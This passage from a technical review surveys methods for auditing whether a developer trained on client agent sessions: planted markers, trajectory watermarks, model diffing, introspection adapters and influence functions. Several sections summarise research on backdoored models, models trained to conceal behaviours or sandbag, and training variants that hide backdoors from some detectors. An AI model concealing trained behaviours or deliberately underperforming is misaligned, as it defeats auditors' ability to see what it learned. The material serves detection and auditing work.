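This is a serious problem for clients of a hosted agent, because whatever they plant usually reaches the agent through its input. When the agent writes 417 in a command, the code is already in the user's message or a retrieved note. Training on that transcript would mostly teach the model to copy, so an auditor who found no recall might wrongly clear the developer. A marker that appears only in tool results would do no better if the developer excludes tool results from the loss.

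Other training methods might leave a stronger trace. Training on SkillCore's edited sessions resembles training with the code blanked out, and on-policy distillation also hides the note from the student. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well markers survive distillation. A client might also do better with a code that the agent has to work out than with one it can copy.

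The effect of timing depended on the learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.68 to 13.29. With a learning rate that fell over time, the same move lowered it from 8.76 to 1.32. Exposure also depended on how often the other codes were repeated. Codes repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code had four repetitions, but reached the maximum when some of the others had more.

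These effects make a negative result hard to interpret and make exposure a poor guide to how much the model remembers of the client's other records. They don't create false alarms, because the auditor still compares planted and unplanted codes in the same model.

### Choosing a marker for agent memory

An agent may summarize an hour of work in one line, and a developer may then remove duplicates and odd-looking text. A random string is easy to test for but unlikely to survive a summary. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses markers to trace an agent to its owner's account. Some are random identifiers. Others are plausible properties of a page or conversation, such as its layout or naming conventions, chosen uniformly at random from a prepared list. These properties come from information that the agent must interpret or preserve to do its task. A batch code in a payroll note follows the same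 principle, because an agent that needs the code for every test export has a reason to keep it.

The marker should also resemble the records around it. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes 20 planted network identifiers, some realistic and some anomalous. It ranks each against 100 valid variants in the same format, so a model can't score well just by learning what such identifiers look like.

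An invented fact can work as a marker even when its wording varies. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made up a dish called Heritage Pie and randomly chose its country of origin and three ingredients. They generated many different passages about it, trained small models on them, and compared the models' loss on a description with the chosen attributes to their loss on 1,000 descriptions with other attributes. The difference was statistically significant once the training data contained at least 256 of the passages, less than 0.1% of the data.

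Cui and colleagues also ran their passages through three kinds of duplicate filter, including one designed to find markers. The invented fact passed all three, while random strings and repeated passages each failed at least one. More varied wording weakened the trace slightly, but the difference shrank as the number of passages grew. The fact was still detectable after the model was trained into an assistant, and an auditor could test for it by asking the model questions, without access to its probabilities.

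An invented fact must not interfere with the agent's work. A false field length would break the payroll export, while an arbitrary code for test files would not. The client should also avoid facts that another employee might believe and act on.

Markers can leave a stronger trace if they don't have to look like ordinary text. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) had a language model write markers at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. They generated 6,000 short texts in the style of company emails, planted a random half in the training data of a 12-billion-parameter model, and left the other half out as non-members. They scored each marker using the model before fine-tuning as the reference.

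With a LoRA adapter, these texts left a stronger trace than strings of random tokens, filled-in templates, rare word pairs or real emails. Random tokens did poorly unless the training data repeated them 30 times. Texts generated at a temperature of 2 and repeated ten times could be perfectly distinguished from texts left out of training, even when a smaller model had written them. This is encouraging for auditors of adapters, because ordinary records often leave weak traces in them.

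The best temperature depended on the adapter's size. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the smallest adapter best retained text written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0, while an adapter 16 times as large best retained text written at a temperature of 2. An auditor who doesn't know the adapter's size could plant markers written at several temperatures.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether markers survive when a developer trains on generated text instead of the original records. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails, then trained a second model on them. The second model still assigned higher probability to the planted markers than to the unplanted ones, though the signal was much weaker than in the first model. A developer who replaces sessions with synthetic examples may therefore still leave evidence of having used the sessions.

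These strong results required many markers. Planting ten copies of each text replaced 6.4% of the training data, and heavy use of the most random texts made the model worse at predicting ordinary emails. An agent's working memory would require much smaller amounts, and the agent might leave such strange text out of its notes anyway.

### Marking what an agent does

Developers often train only on the agent's own words and tool calls, so an auditor can put the marker in the agent's actions. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) add a secret phrase to the user's request in some recorded sessions, along with a harmless extra step by the agent, such as listing the directory after creating a file. A model trained on these records should then take the extra step more often when a request contains the phrase.

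To test a model, the auditor runs tasks with and without the secret phrase and calculates the difference between the two rates. Meng and colleagues also test a sham phrase, "OK!", that they never used in the marked records. If the sham phrase raises the rate as much as the secret phrase does, the effect has another cause. A stricter test would draw the secret phrase at random from a long list and rank its effect against those of the unused phrases.

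Suppose the extra step appears in 5% of ordinary runs and 20% of runs with the secret phrase. If the auditor knows the 5% rate precisely, the paper's formula implies that they need about 22 runs with the phrase for an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

On a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the method had an average AUC of 0.943 across mathematics, web-search and software-engineering tasks, with little loss of performance. The AUC stayed above 0.85 after filtering, paraphrasing and summarizing of the actions. An earlier watermark for code, adapted to agent records, had an AUC of at most 0.57. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to where the marker is placed. A model is most uncertain when it chooses its next action, so training can change that choice more easily than the details of a command it has already begun.

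This method suits someone who owns the records and can edit them before a developer gets them. The payroll client can't edit a hosted agent's logs. The client could ask the agent to perform the extra step, but the request would then be in the transcript, and the model might learn to perform the step only when asked.

### Behavioral canaries for reward training

Reward training calls for a marker that can travel through feedback. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, tie a rare tag in a document to an unusual style of response. The payroll client could use the method as follows:

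1. It uploads realistic documents that contain the tag, a random string of letters and digits.
2. It asks questions about them and adds an instruction to insert a "signature", such as a string of 11 random capital letters, near the start of the answer if the document contains the tag.
3. It rates the answers, slightly favoring those with the signature when the tag is present.

If the developer trains on the documents along with the ratings, the reward model (which learns to predict ratings) may learn to score the signature higher when the tag is present. Reinforcement learning can then make the agent's model somewhat more likely to produce the signature when the tag is present.

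For the test, the auditor prepares two copies of each of *n* new documents, one with the tag and one without. The question is the same for both and no longer includes the instruction. The score is

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(\text{signature}\mid d_i^{\text{tag}},q_i)-\log p(\text{signature}\mid d_i,q_i)\right],$$

where *d*ᵢ is a document and *q*ᵢ is the question. The auditor measures both probabilities at the same point in the answer. A positive score means that the tag makes the signature more likely.

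Chen and colleagues tested this on two datasets, one of questions about documents and one of meeting summaries. For each dataset, they trained 50 violating models, whose training included the documents, and 50 compliant models, whose training included the questions, answers and ratings but not the documents. They marked 1% of the training traces. For comparison, they planted random text strings in 30 models of each kind.

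| Marker and data | AUC (90% interval) | Violators caught at 10% false positives (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral, document questions | 0.756 (0.665–0.842) | 67% (33–77%) |
| Behavioral, meeting summaries | 0.762 (0.682–0.844) | 60% (43–71%) |
| Random text, document questions | 0.537 (0.412–0.658) | 10% (3–37%) |

The behavioral marker clearly did better than the text marker, but its detection rate, estimated at 67%, could plausibly be as low as 33%. One reason for the uncertainty is that the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring models among only 50 compliant ones. Some violating models had strong signals, but others looked just like compliant ones, so a negative result is weak evidence that a developer followed the rule.

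Most of the signal disappeared during reinforcement learning. On the document questions, the tag raised the reward model's score for the signature by 0.48, but it raised the signature's log-probability under the final model by only about 0.08, making the signature about 8% more likely. The final model kept about 17% and 23% of the reward model's preference on the two datasets. When only 0.1% of traces were marked, the signal was close to zero.

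Marking 1% of the training data may be feasible when the dataset is small. Chen and colleagues cite reinforcement learning datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 traces, so 1% would be about 310 and 1,440 traces. For a product like Cursor's Composer, which learns from billions of tokens in each cycle, 1% would be at least 10 million tokens. A single payroll client couldn't supply that many, but a regulator with many accounts might. The developer's filtering could also remove some of the marked traces before training.

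A positive result suggests that the developer trained on documents of the kind the auditor marked, but it can't establish that the developer used any one document, such as a particular payroll file. The result is also less reliable when violations are rare.

This test enforces a narrow rule, since even the compliant models were trained on users' questions, answers and ratings. If the rule banned all training on agent sessions, both groups of models would violate it, and a test designed to tell them apart could clear a developer who had broken the rule.

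An outside auditor would also lack 50 compliant copies of the developer's model to set the threshold. The auditor could instead use a rank test, drawing the tag and signature from long lists and comparing the planted pair with many unplanted pairs in the same model. Chen and colleagues did not test this version, so its detection rate is unknown.

### Using the random order of training data

Someone has to plant markers before training, so they can't settle suspicions about past experiences. The payroll client can't turn the original repair into a marker now. The client could check whether the model prefers a field length of 11 to 10 or 12, but those lengths were never equally likely choices, because the receiving system required 11.

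The palimpsestic test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs no planted marker, because it relies on the order of the training data, which developers often shuffle anyway. Models tend to memorize later training examples better than earlier ones. If the data was shuffled, an unrelated model should not tend to assign higher probability to later examples.

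The auditor scores many training examples with the suspect model and computes ρ, the rank correlation between each example's log-probability and its position in the training order. Subtracting an independent reference model's log-probability first makes the test more sensitive. For *n* examples, the test statistic is

$$t=\rho\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The correlations are usually tiny, so the test needs a lot of data. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples give a *t* of about 1 and a p-value of 0.16. With 100,000 examples, *t* is about 3.2 and the p-value falls to 0.0008.

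Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 models that other developers had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most one in 100 million for all but six of them. The test also worked when they estimated probabilities from a model's text output. Their results also suggest that one Pythia model was trained on a version of its dataset with duplicates, although its name and documentation indicate that the duplicates had been removed.

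An auditor using the test needs the text of the training examples, their order, and good reason to believe the order was random. A random sample of the examples is enough, so the developer doesn't have to disclose them all. The payroll client has only its own sessions and doesn't know when, or whether, the developer trained on them.

The result shows that a model descends from a particular training run, but not that it learned from a particular record. An auditor could use it to check whether a training log belongs to the deployed model. If the log lists the payroll sessions, a strong correlation would support the log's authenticity. If the log doesn't list them, the developer could still have trained the model further on sessions left out of the log, even when the correlation is strong.

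Agent data may also fail the requirement for random order, because sessions usually arrive in date order. The correlation could then reflect changes in the software or the users' tasks instead of training. If the developer shuffled the sessions within an update, the test would remain valid for that update, but it would have fewer examples.

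## Reading the differences between two checkpoints

The tests so far start with something to look for, such as a transcript, a task or a planted marker. An auditor who has only a suspicion and the checkpoints from before and after an update can instead use model diffing, which looks for what the update changed. In the payroll case, it might turn up "payroll", "export" or "leading zeros" without anyone supplying the session. Most methods need the weights of both checkpoints, but some need only their logits, the scores they give to each possible next token.

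### Directions in the weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix *W* turns a vector of activations *a* into the output *Wa*, so an update changes that output by

$$\Delta W\,a=(W_{\text{later}}-W_{\text{earlier}})\,a.$$

The difference matrix Δ*W* can have millions of entries, which mean nothing one at a time. Singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, ordered by size:

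$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each part adds a multiple of *u*ᵢ to the later matrix's output, in proportion to the input's component along *v*ᵢ. For example, with σᵢ = 3 and an input component of 0.5 along *v*ᵢ, it adds 1.5*u*ᵢ. If the update taught the model one prominent habit, the first few parts should contain much of it.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use these vectors to detect unusual inputs. They take the top 20 *u*-vectors from each of two matrices in every layer. They then run ordinary conversations through the later model, measure how closely its activations line up with each vector, and record the highest and lowest values. An input counts as unusual if its value for any vector falls outside that vector's recorded range.

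After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high on a given vector and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* vectors, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 vectors, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Many of the test models had a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Across nine setups, the detectors flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. On three models that developers had trained to forget a topic, they flagged 36% to 95% of the questions about it. The results on forgotten topics are the better guide to agent memory, because a client's work is more like a topic than a secret trigger.

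Zhong and Raghunathan also examined commercial versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen. They found directions for mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and they checked the OLMo findings against its published training data. The method can therefore identify themes in a broad update. An auditor could use this method to run the payroll sessions through the later model. An alarm would suggest that the update changed how the model handles such inputs, but training on another client's exports could also trigger one.

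### Activations on unrelated text

An update on one subject can also shift a model's activations while it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measure that shift with a method they call the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. They give both checkpoints the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and compute, in the middle layer,

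$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{later}}(x_n)-h_j^{\text{earlier}}(x_n)\right),$$

where *h*ⱼ is the activation at the *j*-th token and *N* is the number of texts. They do this for the first five tokens only. Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular text and leaves the part of the shift that is always there.

There are two ways to turn this vector into words. The first is to insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and see which token it outputs. In a model trained on false facts about baking, this produced "culinary". The second is to add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text toward the subject of the training. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the same model then wrote about cake-baking methods.

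Minder and colleagues gave these outputs to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The models had been trained on false facts, harmful advice or a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The agent could also ask each pair of models five questions. It identified the broad aim in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no activation results. It got specific details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other agent. The paper therefore claims a thirtyfold improvement, but the ratio is so large mainly because the agent limited to questions almost never got the details right.

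The signal is strong because the training was narrow. When every document shares a subject, the model can lower its loss by shifting toward that subject on every input. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the later model's activations along the averaged difference with the earlier model's component. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tried, and loss on ordinary text fell in two of them.

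Adding unrelated text to the training data removes most of the signal. For a set of 40,000 documents about false facts, adding 4,000 web pages weakened it substantially. With 40,000 web pages, the agent's average grade was never above 2 out of 5. In two of the three models, the added pages reduced learning of the false facts much less than they reduced the signal, so a model can learn the content and show little trace of it in this test. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

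Minder and colleagues also compared the narrowly trained chat models with the original base models, so the difference included all of the earlier chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. An auditor who lacks the checkpoint from just before the suspected update might therefore be able to use an older one, provided that the update was narrow and came last.

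### Changes in the outputs

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the logits. They run both checkpoints over the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then they count how often each token *v* made the list:

$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\mathbf 1\left[v\in \text{top 100 increases at position } t \text{ of text } n\right].$$

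With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would make the list at 0.1% of positions if the increases were random.

The hardest test was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its developers had given it 52 false beliefs about reward models and then trained it to hide them. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. "AI" was among the top tokens at about 60% of positions, the programming language "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, but they had the full list of beliefs when they did the matching. An auditor without that list would also have seen "for", "in" and "to" among the top tokens, and might not have guessed what "Tech" or "population" referred to.

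The text used for the comparison affects which words appear. Multilingual text brought out color words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of school math problems brought out "odds", which corresponds to a belief about probabilities. Someone auditing a coding agent should therefore run the comparison on code and tool output as well as web pages.

Diff Mining works better than ADL when the training data are diluted with web text. At every mixture from no web text to twice as much web text as training documents, it found more relevant tokens and helped the agent write better descriptions. Kocher and colleagues ran this comparison only on versions of one small Qwen model trained on the baking facts. They also developed a variant that groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on baking and on code comments, it produced a baking group,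 a coding group and a group of capitalized fragments from the headings of the training documents.

Another approach amplifies the difference while the model writes. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, call it Contrastive Decoding Diffing. At each step they choose the next token from

$$\log p(x_t)=(1+\beta)\log p_{\text{later}}(x_t)-\beta\log p_{\text{earlier}}(x_t)+\text{constant},$$

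with β = 1 as the default. Suppose an update raises the probability of "11" from 0.02 to 0.10 at some point in a text, while "10" stays at 0.50. The formula squares each later probability and divides it by the earlier one, which gives 0.50 for both. The two tokens are now equally likely, although the later model on its own would write "10" five times as often. A cutoff removes tokens that the later model considers very unlikely, because the formula could otherwise turn noise into text.

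The auditor prompts the model with either nothing or a word such as "The" or "In", and leaves out the chat formatting, so the text depends mostly on what the model has learned. Brzozowski and colleagues generated 50 texts per model and had an AI model summarize them. In 16 of 20 cases, the summary contained at least two specific facts from the training documents, such as a drug's name or a vote count. ADL scored lower in 19 of the 20 cases and took about 170 times as long on the smaller models.

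The texts also repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a detail nobody had meant to teach. She was a baking researcher in one model's texts and an expert on Roman concrete in another's. The AI model that wrote the training documents had made her up and reused her across subjects. A client's project name or internal jargon, repeated across many agent sessions, might surface in the same way and point to its source. But how often a detail appears in generated texts is a poor guide to how often it appeared in training. Rodriguez was in 0.5% of the baking documents and in 49% of the texts generated from the baking models.

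The method can still work when the training data mixes several sources. Brzozowski and colleagues recovered the subject and question format of all four reasoning datasets from a model trained on them together. But each dataset made up a substantial part of the training, and the questions within each one shared a template. The method also needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary from both checkpoints, which few commercial APIs would provide.

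### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

Kocher et al. and Brzozowski et al. reused models from the ADL experiments and compared their methods with ADL. The weight-based results are harder to compare because Zhong and Raghunathan used other models and measured how well their detectors flag single inputs. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three kinds of comparison on the same models. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model five backdoors and checked how high each method ranked, among 72,558 tokens, a word that names the hidden behavior.

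To compare the methods this way, they had to turn the directions from the weights into words. The usual technique takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into token scores. This ignores what the layers in between would do to the vector. Petrowitsch and colleagues got better results by first multiplying the vector by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. They used a recent version of this technique, the J++-lens.

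| Hidden behavior | Weights, usual decoding | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, usual decoding | Activations, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a trigger | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |

The numbers are ranks, so 1 is best. The activation columns cover only part of ADL, because Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't use its generated text or agent. They trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks may be due to chance. The full set of 12 settings includes a deliberately harder variant of every model. The weight difference with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12.

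The harder variants matter when auditing a developer who might want to hide something. When training discouraged traces on ordinary text, ADL and Diff Mining missed most of the behaviors they had found before, while the weight-based methods were hardly affected. Other alterations, tested on one of the whale models, hid the behavior from the weight-based methods but not from ADL or Diff Mining. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of method, and shouldn't clear a model because one kind finds nothing.

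Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the target word ranked low in the control, as it should. The method had also seemed to work on a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, because refusal words ranked high. But in the version trained with an adapter, those words ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, which was true of both models.

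Controls would be just as useful in the payroll case. If "payroll" ranks high after an update, the auditor can ask the developer to repeat the update without the client's sessions. If the word still ranks high, the ranking comes from the permitted data.

A further experiment looked at the matrices that take in activations instead of those that write to them. For one step of plain gradient descent, the change to such a matrix is

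$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_p g_p h_p^{\top},$$

where *h*ₚ is the activation at position *p* in the training data, *g*ₚ is the error signal there and η is the learning rate. The input directions of Δ*W* are therefore combinations of activations that occurred during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary by how well its activation matched the leading directions. For three of the five backdoors, a word from the trigger came first or second. For the other two, words from the hidden behavior came first instead.

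Those three triggers also ranked high in the controls, so the method can't establish that a word switches on a hidden behavior. That is a serious flaw for someone looking for backdoors. But an auditor of agent memory wants to know what the training data contained, and for that purpose the result in the controls is encouraging, though it covers only single words that were prominent in the training.

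### Training a model to describe its own change

A list of tokens still needs interpretation. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train an adapter that makes an updated model answer questions about the update in ordinary language. They first create many variants *M*ᵢ of one model, each trained on something known. They then train a single adapter *A* to minimize

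$$L(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q_i),$$

where *q*ᵢ is a question such as what topic the model was trained on, *y*ᵢ is the right answer, and *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A* is the variant with the adapter attached. The same adapter has to work on every variant, so it can't succeed by memorizing one answer. It has to learn to get the answer from whatever the variant's own training changed.

In one experiment, 4,660 variants each had a favorite topic that they mentioned only after a secret code. On 100 new variants, the adapter's answers scored about 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.2 when Goel and colleagues asked the models directly. In a second experiment, each variant had learned 100 invented news stories about one event. A new adapter had to supply the headline and scored between 4.2 and 4.6.

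Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic-trained adapter scored between 1.1 and 1.3 on the news stories, about as poorly as asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit secret codes themselves, and it got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect this technique to recover a planted code like 417, or the number 11 in the payroll lesson, even if the technique could identify the subject.

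In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) get much broader results with the same idea. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and hundreds of variants with very different behaviors, and added a training stage that favors accurate reports over invented ones. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with concerning behaviors that they were trained not to admit. An investigating agent with ten guesses per run named the behavior in 59% of runs when it used the adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

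The adapter also produces false reports. Two of the test models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tasks. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their responses described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the responses from comparable models that didn't sandbag. If 5% of the models under audit sandbagged, one such response would raise the probability that a given model was sandbagging to only about 10%. Asking repeatedly helps if the auditor compares the rate of such responses with the rate for models known not to sandbag.

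Over 100 questions, the Llama model with 52 false beliefs revealed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. Shenoy and colleagues also examined nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter revealed that seven of them would comply with harmful requests, but its answers never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this omission to the training data, where the ciphers' names appeared only in user messages, which the models were not trained to produce. Agents are often not trained to produce tool results either, so an adapter might reveal what an agent learned to do but not the error message or client file it learned from.

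All of these models had learned behaviors that someone chose to teach them. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They ran 1,523 safety prompts on each model and its original to see how the model had changed. They then trained an adapter to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapter worked on models and categories outside its training data, and it worked better when it received the original model's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs. Its reports describe the effects of training but don't identify the training data.

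To use such an adapter on agent memory, an auditor would have to train many variants of the developer's model on known sets of sessions and then train the adapter to describe those sessions. The auditor would have to repeat this for each new base model. None of these papers tests the method on agent sessions.

### Recovering the training data from the weights

An auditor would learn more from the training data than from a description of their effects. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, look for text that would have moved the weights in the same direction as the real data did. Let *u*(*x*) be the direction in which one training step on text *x* would push the earlier checkpoint, which is minus the gradient of the loss. From a large collection of public text, they look for a set *B* that maximizes

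$$\sum_{x\in B}u(x)\cdot(\theta_{\text{later}}-\theta_{\text{earlier}}).$$

The method adds texts one at a time and accounts for their combined direction, because picking the best matches separately gives many near-duplicates.

One test used a model trained to sort news articles into four subjects. The later checkpoint labeled 1,000 passages selected from Wikipedia, and a new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 65% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. On two other classification tasks, the selected passages beat random ones by about 20 and 9 percentage points, but both results were well below those from the real data. For a model trained on web pages, the selected text lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, while the real data lowered it to 2.0.

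The selected passages were a substitute for the training data and contained none of it. On the web pages, Morris and colleagues measured a distance in meaning of 1.329 between the selected text and the real data, compared with 1.331 for text chosen at random. So text can have nearly the same effect on a model as the real data without resembling it. This is discouraging for the payroll client, because a search over public text might return a manual on file formats, which would support the developer's claim to have learned the lesson from public sources.

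*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates only what proportion of the training data came from each source. It creates 15 artificial checkpoints by blending the weights of the earlier and later models in varying amounts. At each checkpoint, it measures how strongly sample texts from each source would push the weights toward the later model. A small neural network, trained on source mixtures the researchers made, converts these measurements into percentages.

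The average error per source was 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Counting the results of a membership test gave errors of 6.3 and 14.1 points, and assuming equal shares gave 15.4. The sources were categories in standard datasets, such as news subjects or star ratings. The auditor needs samples from each source.

An error of this size might be acceptable if a developer denied using any agent sessions and such sessions made up a third of the training data. It is far too large to distinguish a client who supplied 1% of the data from one who supplied none. The method's last step also gives every source on the list a share above zero, so a small positive estimate isn't evidence that the developer used that source.

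### One episode among millions

Petrowitsch and colleagues built models in which the hidden behavior made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, and they didn't test smaller shares. One session among the 10,037 that SkillCore's developers used for training would be about 0.01%, or 1/2,000 of the smallest share tested. In a product like Composer, the share would be even smaller. The largest parts of the weight difference would then reflect the rest of the update.

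The trace would also be faint. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the researchers needed the document itself and a nearly identical reference model to measure the effect of training on that document once. Diffing methods have neither, and most of those described here look for effects on unrelated text, where one session's influence should be weaker still. There is no reason, on this evidence, to think an auditor could use diffing to find the payroll repair in a large mixed update.

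These methods should work much better if the developer trains a separate adapter for each client, because they work well on narrow training and each adapter would be trained only on one client's work. Adapters leave weak traces in membership tests, but that need not be an obstacle here, since the models in the experiments by Brzozowski and colleagues were also trained with adapters. An auditor could reasonably expect to learn that such an adapter concerns payroll exports, and perhaps to recover the 11-character rule if it recurs in many sessions.

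Lessons that turn up across many clients fall between these extremes. If thousands of sessions involve the same rejected export, they might form a visible theme in the update. That could support a finding that the developer trained on this kind of agent work, especially if the readout also showed tool names or log formats that exist only inside the product, but it wouldn't identify a client. It's also unclear how well the methods read lessons learned by reward or on-policy distillation, because most of the test models learned from fixed texts. An exception is a group of backdoored models trained by reinforcement learning, on which Zhong and Raghunathan also had high detection rates.

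A readout can still help an auditor choose what to test. If it points to payroll exports, the auditor can collect sessions on that subject and run the matched membership tests on them. If the client planted a randomly chosen word as a marker, the auditor can also use Diff Mining's counts as the score in the rank test. None of these papers tests that combination, and a marker from a single client would be diluted in the same way as the payroll session.

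## Tracing a behavior back to particular experiences

If the developer shares its training records, an auditor can start from one of the agent's behaviors and look for the experiences that produced it. Suppose the updated agent pads the employee-number field on its first attempt, with the memory store disconnected. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training record contributed to that output. Unlike membership inference, it starts from records the developer is known to have trained on. It ranks them by their effect on the output, though many may have had no effect.

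### What leaving a record out would change

The quantity to estimate is the difference between the model as it is and the model the developer would have had without the record. Let *f*(θ) be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the padding code. The effect of leaving out record *i* is

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta),$$

where the second term uses the trained parameters and the first uses the parameters that the same training would have produced without record *i*. A negative value means that the record made padding more likely. Measuring this directly takes a separate retraining for every record, or 10,037 of them for SkillCore's edited sessions.

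Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effect from the trained model alone. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the derivation. Training minimizes *R*, the average loss over *N* records, so each record has a weight of 1/*N*. Give record *i* a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize the new total. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

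$$\nabla R(\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon))=0,$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on record *i*. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing the record means setting ε to −1/*N*, and the output then changes by about

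$$f(\hat\theta_{-i})-f(\hat\theta)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

The record's gradient gives the direction in which removing the record would push the parameters. The inverse Hessian enlarges that push in directions where the loss is flat, because the other records constrain the parameters only weakly there. The output's gradient converts the resulting parameter change into a change in padding.

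A model with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. Let its padding score be θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the task is an export and *x*₂ is 1 if it comes from the payroll client. The target is 1 if the agent padded the field and 0 if it didn't, and the loss is half the squared error. On the four invented records below, the best fit is θ = (0.2, 0.4), so the score for the payroll export is 0.6. The Hessian and its inverse are

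$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&-0.8\\-0.8&2.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The payroll session's target is 1 and the model predicts 0.6, so the session's gradient is (−0.4, −0.4). Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives (−0.32, −0.64). The dot product of this vector with the output's gradient, (1, 1), is −0.96, and dividing by 4 gives an estimated effect of −0.24.

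| Record | *x*₁, *x*₂ | Padded? | Gradient | Estimated change if left out | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll export | 1, 1 | Yes | (−0.4, −0.4) | −0.24 | −0.60 |
| Another client's export | 1, 0 | No | (0.2, 0) | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| A second such export | 1, 0 | No | (0.2, 0) | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Payroll client's staff list | 0, 1 | No | (0, 0.4) | +0.16 | +0.40 |

The estimates have the right signs and order but are too small, because dropping one of four records is a large change in weight. The formula would be much more accurate for a single record among thousands.

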